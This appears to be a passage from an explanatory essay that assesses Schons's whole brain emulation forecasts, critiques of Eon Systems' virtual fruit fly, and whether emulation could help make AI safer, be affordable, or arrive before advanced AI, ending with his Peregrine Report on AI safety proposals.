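In about 20% of the runs, emulation never arrived because hardware never became good enough. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* repeats the 2064 median without mentioning this. An earlier version of the paper, with different data on computing prices, gave 2059. *Computing cost floor soon*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objected that Sandberg had assumed computing would soon stop getting cheaper, and he later acknowledged that this assumption was pessimistic.

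Schons's late-2040s estimate would fall in the earliest quarter of Sandberg's successful runs, while Schons's conservative range, from the late 2060s to the late 2090s, begins after Sandberg's median. This overlap only weakly supports either forecast. Sandberg describes his inputs as his own guesses, and hardware was the last to arrive in 56% of his runs, whereas Schons thinks hardware will arrive without a dedicated effort and biological data will come last.

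### Could AI shorten the schedule?

Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but he doubts the gains will multiply across a process of dozens of interdependent steps. Technicians can't fix, stain and expand tissue faster than the chemistry allows. Much of the skill is tacit and takes years of hands-on training to acquire. Specialised equipment is expensive, and ethical rules limit work on human brain tissue. New findings could also add work, for instance if an accurate model of a neuron turned out to need hundreds of protein labels.

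His own figures weaken part of this argument. In 2022, turning a scan of a mouse brain into traced neurons would have taken 1,000 GPUs 226 years. He now estimates one to two years, because algorithms and chips have improved. Proofreading made up more than 95% of the Wellcome Trust's estimate, and AI has improved that step the most. His mouse date also depends on predicting function from structure, which is itself a machine-learning problem.

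AI has also advanced a great deal since he wrote, and in 2026 it does most of the programming at the leading AI companies and a growing share of their research. That makes it hard to defend a forecast for the 2040s that assumes research will continue at roughly its 2025 pace.

The LessWrong post estimates how long the physical work would take if AI removed every other obstacle. Chemically preparing a human brain would take several weeks, however many machines were available. Scanning it within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000–2,000 laboratory workers. The writer's most optimistic total, including experiments on how neurons behave and a trial run on mice, is about six months with some $10 billion of equipment, though more than a year is more realistic. These rough calculations assume AI far more capable than human researchers, but they suggest that Schons's point about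 tissue explains a delay of months or a few years, not decades. The rest of his schedule is for inventing methods, raising money and recovering from failures, and AI could speed up at least the invention of methods. His error bars don't allow for an emulation arriving early.

AI makes less difference to the first milestone because somebody still has to record from thousands of living neurons in flies or fish. Three to eight years is a short time for that.

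### The Eon fly

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company had released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. If the claim were true, Schons's first milestone, a fly emulation, would have been reached years earlier than he expected.

*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how Eon Systems joined Shiu's 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published virtual body with 87 joints. Shiu worked on the project and holds equity in the company. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the software activates the matching taste neurons in the brain model and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and converts this into commands such as "turn" or "groom".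 Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

Eon acknowledges that its model uses only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and that its team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. It calls the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Of the items on Schons's list, the Eon fly has a wiring diagram and a virtual body, but lacks detailed neurons, changing connections and interacting neuromodulators.

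*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique on LessWrong, argues that the controllers produce most of the simulated fly's behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script with rules such as "if dust, groom" could have produced a similar video.

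Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate the model's activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might have done as well as Eon's brain model, and that Eon had not published enough to rule this out. Shiu concedes in the same article that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

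Brunton's experiment also has weaknesses. One peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx* agreed that her team was right to challenge Eon, but wanted a comparison with a random or shuffled network. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have contributed something useful to the walking. The experiment still shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of an accurate brain model when a trained network sits between the brain and the legs.

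New wiring maps have since filled one of Eon's gaps. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Hobbyists soon used it to "play" video games. But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He adds that the map still leaves out the delays at synapses and the cells' electrical properties.

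Researchers have begun to run such maps in virtual bodies without training them first, as in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). This is a better test of what the wiring contributes. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports in its subtitle that "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

Wiring data for a fly emulation is therefore ahead of schedule, but recordings of neural activity are not. According to the LessWrong critique, it will take years more work to measure how each of the fly's thousands of cell types responds to its inputs and to image brains during natural behaviour. The critique also reports that much of the fly neuroscience community thought an upload was decades away. An upload here means a copy of one particular fly, which is more than Schons is forecasting, but his emulation would need many of the same measurements.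 The early end of his range, around 2028, now looks very unlikely, and the early 2030s are realistic only if someone pays for those recordings soon.

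## Does he think brain emulation would make AI safer?

Schons once hoped it would, but he is now less sure. In his 2026 essay, he writes that when he began researching brain emulation, he mainly wanted to limit the risks and harms of advanced AI. He thought that if people could put thought and behaviour from human brains directly into AI models, the models might act more in line with human values. He is now "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development", and he thinks emulation's other uses may be worth more.

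His reason for doubt, fast progress in AI, makes it less likely that emulation will arrive in time to help, but it doesn't affect whether an AI modelled on a brain would share human values. He may doubt that too, though he doesn't say why.

In the introduction to their preprint, Zanichelli and four colleagues write that "others" anticipate AI systems built like a human brain, which might make alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) easier. They never endorse this hope themselves. Schons announced the final release in January 2026 with a post called *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. It reprints a summary saying that emulations could help explain cognition, disease and perhaps consciousness, but AI safety does not come up.

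### Where the hope came from

Other people were already working on the idea. Schons first heard anyone discuss emulation seriously in 2023, the year of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*. At a Foresight workshop on the subject, David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by "davidad", presented a plan for uploading human brains. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* is a written dialogue about the plan with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its organiser considered the plan "huge if true" but found that few people knew about it.

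According to Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*, 60 experts met in Berkeley for two days in May 2024 to discuss whether emulation and other neurotechnology could help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann of Foresight. The resulting report, Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), includes a piece on connectomics and AI safety by Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, which is developing protein barcodes. Schons and Freeman, who thank Payne among other experts, started their own project six months later. They presented the results in *Human vs. Machine & Launch of the 2025 WBE Report*, a talk that Foresight recorded in November 2025.

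### The argument step by step

The case for emulation as a route to safer AI needs several things to be true, and Schons defends only one of them at length:

| Step | Schons's position |
|---|---|
| Scientists can build a faithful emulation of a human brain | Defends it in detail |
| An AI that works like a human brain will have human values | Once hoped so, now "less certain" |
| Those values survive when people copy the emulation, speed it up, make it smarter or transfer its behaviour to other AI | Doesn't discuss it |
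| Emulation arrives before other kinds of AI become too powerful | Doubts it, because AI is moving fast |
| Developers use emulations even if other AI is cheaper and more capable | Doesn't discuss it |

The claim about values is weaker than it looks, even for a perfect copy. People can be cruel and dishonest as well as kind, and nobody knows how a person would behave as software that could copy and modify itself.

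Schons's plan for large brains relies on structure-to-function prediction, in which a machine-learning model estimates how unrecorded neurons behave. Each wrong estimate could make the emulation less human without making it less capable. The emulation might act like a person for 30 seconds but stop doing so over days, because its rules for learning differ from a person's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong post that draws on Schons's report, compares such errors to the effects of drugs and sleep loss. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and sleep loss impairs memory, although neither rewires the whole brain. The writer thinks a flawed upload could easily be "effectively drunk or insane".

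Making the emulation smarter would be a far bigger change than any drug. The writer also expects the effects to be harder to interpret than those of changing an artificial system whose designers control the architecture.

### Generic brains and trusted people

Many safety plans depend on emulating particular people. For example, a company that had to supervise thousands of AI systems might copy one careful and honest person many times and run the copies faster than real time. People would trust the copies because they knew the original.

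This wouldn't be possible with the first emulations, which Schons expects to be generic, without any one person's memories or character. A generic human emulation would have no record of keeping promises or resisting pressure, so its makers would have to test it to find out what it was like, as they already do with ordinary AI. Copying a specific person would require mapping that person's own brain wiring, and today's methods for doing that destroy the brain.

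Sandberg gave two reasons for emulating brains in a footnote to *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). One is that nobody can work out another way to build AI. The other is that somebody wants to copy existing brains for their properties or individuality. AI developers have since found another way, and generic emulations don't preserve individuality, so the remaining reason is to copy the properties human brains have in common.

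Some of those properties could still matter for safety. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn from the parts that steer, which supply drives such as hunger and the wish for company. He also discusses building AI with human-like social instincts. If most people share the circuits behind those instincts, a generic brain map could help researchers find them, possibly without a complete emulation. This is probably the most promising version of Schons's original hope, though he doesn't make the argument.

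### Would it arrive in time?

Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Even if AI progress were slow, and AI didn't outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until about 2050, emulation would arrive at about the same time only if everything in his plan went well. With his error bars, it could come decades later. AI could also become dangerous long before it outperforms strong professionals in all of those occupations.

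The LessWrong writer broadly agrees with Schons's dates for emulation but expects AGI sooner, within 20 years and probably within five to ten (about 2031 to 2036). If that is right, a human emulation would come more than a decade too late to make AI safer.

AI could speed up neuroscience more than Schons expects, but emulation would still arrive too late. An AI that could do decades of brain research in a year or two would have to exist before the emulation did, and it would be the kind of AI that emulation was supposed to make safe. Emulation could come first only if AI progress stalled or governments halted it.

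### Would it help if it did?

The LessWrong writer also asks whether emulations would be useful if they were available during the transition to AGI, and concludes that they mostly wouldn't be. Much of the case is about cost. The writer starts from the report's more detailed computing scenario, in which each neuron has five compartments, and adjusts it for more efficient methods. A single human emulation would then need 10,000–40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. The writer takes 20,000 as a central estimate:

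- **Cost:** at $2 per chip-hour, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.
- **Speed:** it could run at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000–40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour.
- **Numbers:** 1% of the computing power projected for AI at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations.
- **Alternative use:** the chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250–2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

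These are rough calculations based on current prices, and the writer made them with a lot of help from the AI model Claude. If the cost of computing halved every two years for 20 years, an emulation would cost about $40 an hour, less than the professional. But ordinary AI would get cheaper too, so emulations would still struggle to compete for work that didn't require a human mind.

One such use would be to study a working set of human values inside a computer, which would take far fewer emulations than a digital workforce. The writer replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that interviewing people, unlike emulating them, doesn't require killing them. That reply is only partly convincing, because a system can describe human values accurately without being guided by them, and an emulation might show how values come to control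 behaviour. The writer concedes that neuroscience could help explain this, but expects the research to do so long before anyone completes an emulation.

The post's best case for funding emulation now is a world that halts AI development and waits for emulations to catch up. Earlier funding helps there only if the halt would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and the money makes it arrive Δ months sooner. The chance that the money makes the difference is roughly:

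hΔe^(−hT), which is at most Δ/(eT)

The writer estimates that $100 million, the sum Schons wants for a fly brain emulation, would save about 0.3 months out of 12. This gives a maximum of 0.9%, but the writer uses 0.3% as more realistic. The writer multiplies that 0.3% by a 1% chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees to a halt, and by a 10-percentage-point cut in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) if emulations arrive in time. The result is a risk reduction of about three in a million.

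Every input is a guess, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The calculation is still useful because it shows how many unlikely things have to happen together. It leaves out the scientific and medical benefits, which are now Schons's main reasons for wanting emulations.

### Mining brains for algorithms

In his guide, Schons describes a different benefit, this one for AI developers. He wants researchers to search brains for efficient algorithms, much as they have searched plants and animals for drugs. He calculates that an adult fruit fly uses about 60 joules over its 60-day life, in which it walks, flies, fights and courts. A modern AI chip uses 700 joules a second, so it uses that much in about a tenth of a second, enough to write roughly 75 words.

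The comparison is between two different tasks, writing text and living as a fly, and much of the fly's efficiency may come from its cells, which an emulation wouldn't have. Schons allows 20,000 GPUs for emulating a human brain with simple neurons. At 700 watts each, they would draw 14 megawatts, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. To save energy, engineers would have to understand the brain's methods and build them into other systems.

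Some critics of emulation research accept that a true human emulation might be very good for the world, but argue that trying to build one would make AI more dangerous. Researchers would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns or of a small piece of cortex. Copying something that makes brains intelligent is probably easier than copying everything that makes a person decent, so the dangerous knowledge would come first. AI companies would be better placed than neuroscientists to exploit it. A project that stalled after solving most of the problem could therefore do more harm than no project at all.

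Schons's schedule makes this objection stronger, because it puts a fly or fish emulation more than a decade before a human one. If his plan worked, AI developers could get efficient algorithms from the small brains many years before anyone had the safety benefit, which depends on human values and so requires a human brain. He lists better AI and robotics among the attractions of emulation but doesn't discuss this risk in his essay or his guide, both of which leave out the ethics.

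One reply is that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. Some of the critics acknowledge this, but answer that neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough to offer much. The LessWrong writer estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive only about a day sooner, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience.

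Another reply is that some of the work is safer than the rest. Mapping a brain's wiring doesn't by itself reveal how the brain learns, and Byrnes has argued that connectomics looks good for AI safety. A project could also stop at an emulation with frozen connections, but that emulation couldn't learn, so it would be of little use as a trusted colleague.

The possible benefit and harm both shrink as ordinary AI improves. AI companies have made much progress without copying brains, so an algorithm from a fly's brain may add little to what they have. The harm would be greater if Byrnes is right that brain-inspired methods may be the most plausible route to AGI, since Schons's programme would then produce some of what is still needed to build it.

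### Misery, bliss and AI welfare

Finally, Schons thinks emulation might help protect AI systems themselves. He suggests in his guide that emulations might show which patterns of neural firing make a life miserable or blissful, and that researchers could then look for something comparable in the parameters of AI models. He thinks this might be "key" to AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems can suffer or flourish and what people would owe them if so.

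Findings about brains are hard to apply to AI models. Schons himself stresses that artificial neural networks have very little in common with brain tissue. A firing pattern that accompanies pain in a mouse may have no counterpart in a language model, or a similar pattern may do something unrelated there. Researchers would first need a theory of which features of the pattern matter, and an emulation could help them test that theory by letting them change one feature at a time.

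The same experiments could cause the suffering they were meant to study, since running a faithful emulation in a miserable state might harm it if it can feel anything. The LessWrong writer raises a related worry that training a cheaper AI to imitate an emulated person could mean putting that person through years of experience to generate the training data.

### The Peregrine Report

Schons's most direct work on AI risk, MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025), is not about brains. He and his colleagues interviewed 48 experts from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and several government AI safety institutes. They asked each expert which projects, given unlimited money and talent, would do most over the next two years to put humanity on track for transformative AI. Schons designed the method and led the synthesis and most of the interviews.

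The project began as preparation for a retreat run by Halcyon Futures, where senior participants challenged and ranked the proposals. The final report contains 208 proposals in eight areas, including technical alignment research, international coordination and preparing for crises. Their range surprised Schons most. He concluded that progress on AI safety doesn't depend on a theoretical breakthrough, and that people could do plenty now. His team shared the results with the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and other funders.

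The method was good for collecting ideas but couldn't show which would work. The experts didn't have to consider cost or the supply of qualified people, and many worked for the companies whose risks they were discussing.

His account of the project doesn't mention brain emulation. That isn't strong evidence that the experts rejected it, because the two-year limit excludes anything that needs a human emulation in the 2040s. But he chose that limit because the heads of leading AI companies had begun to predict transformative AI by 2026 or 2027, and he saw no comprehensive guide to what might work that quickly.
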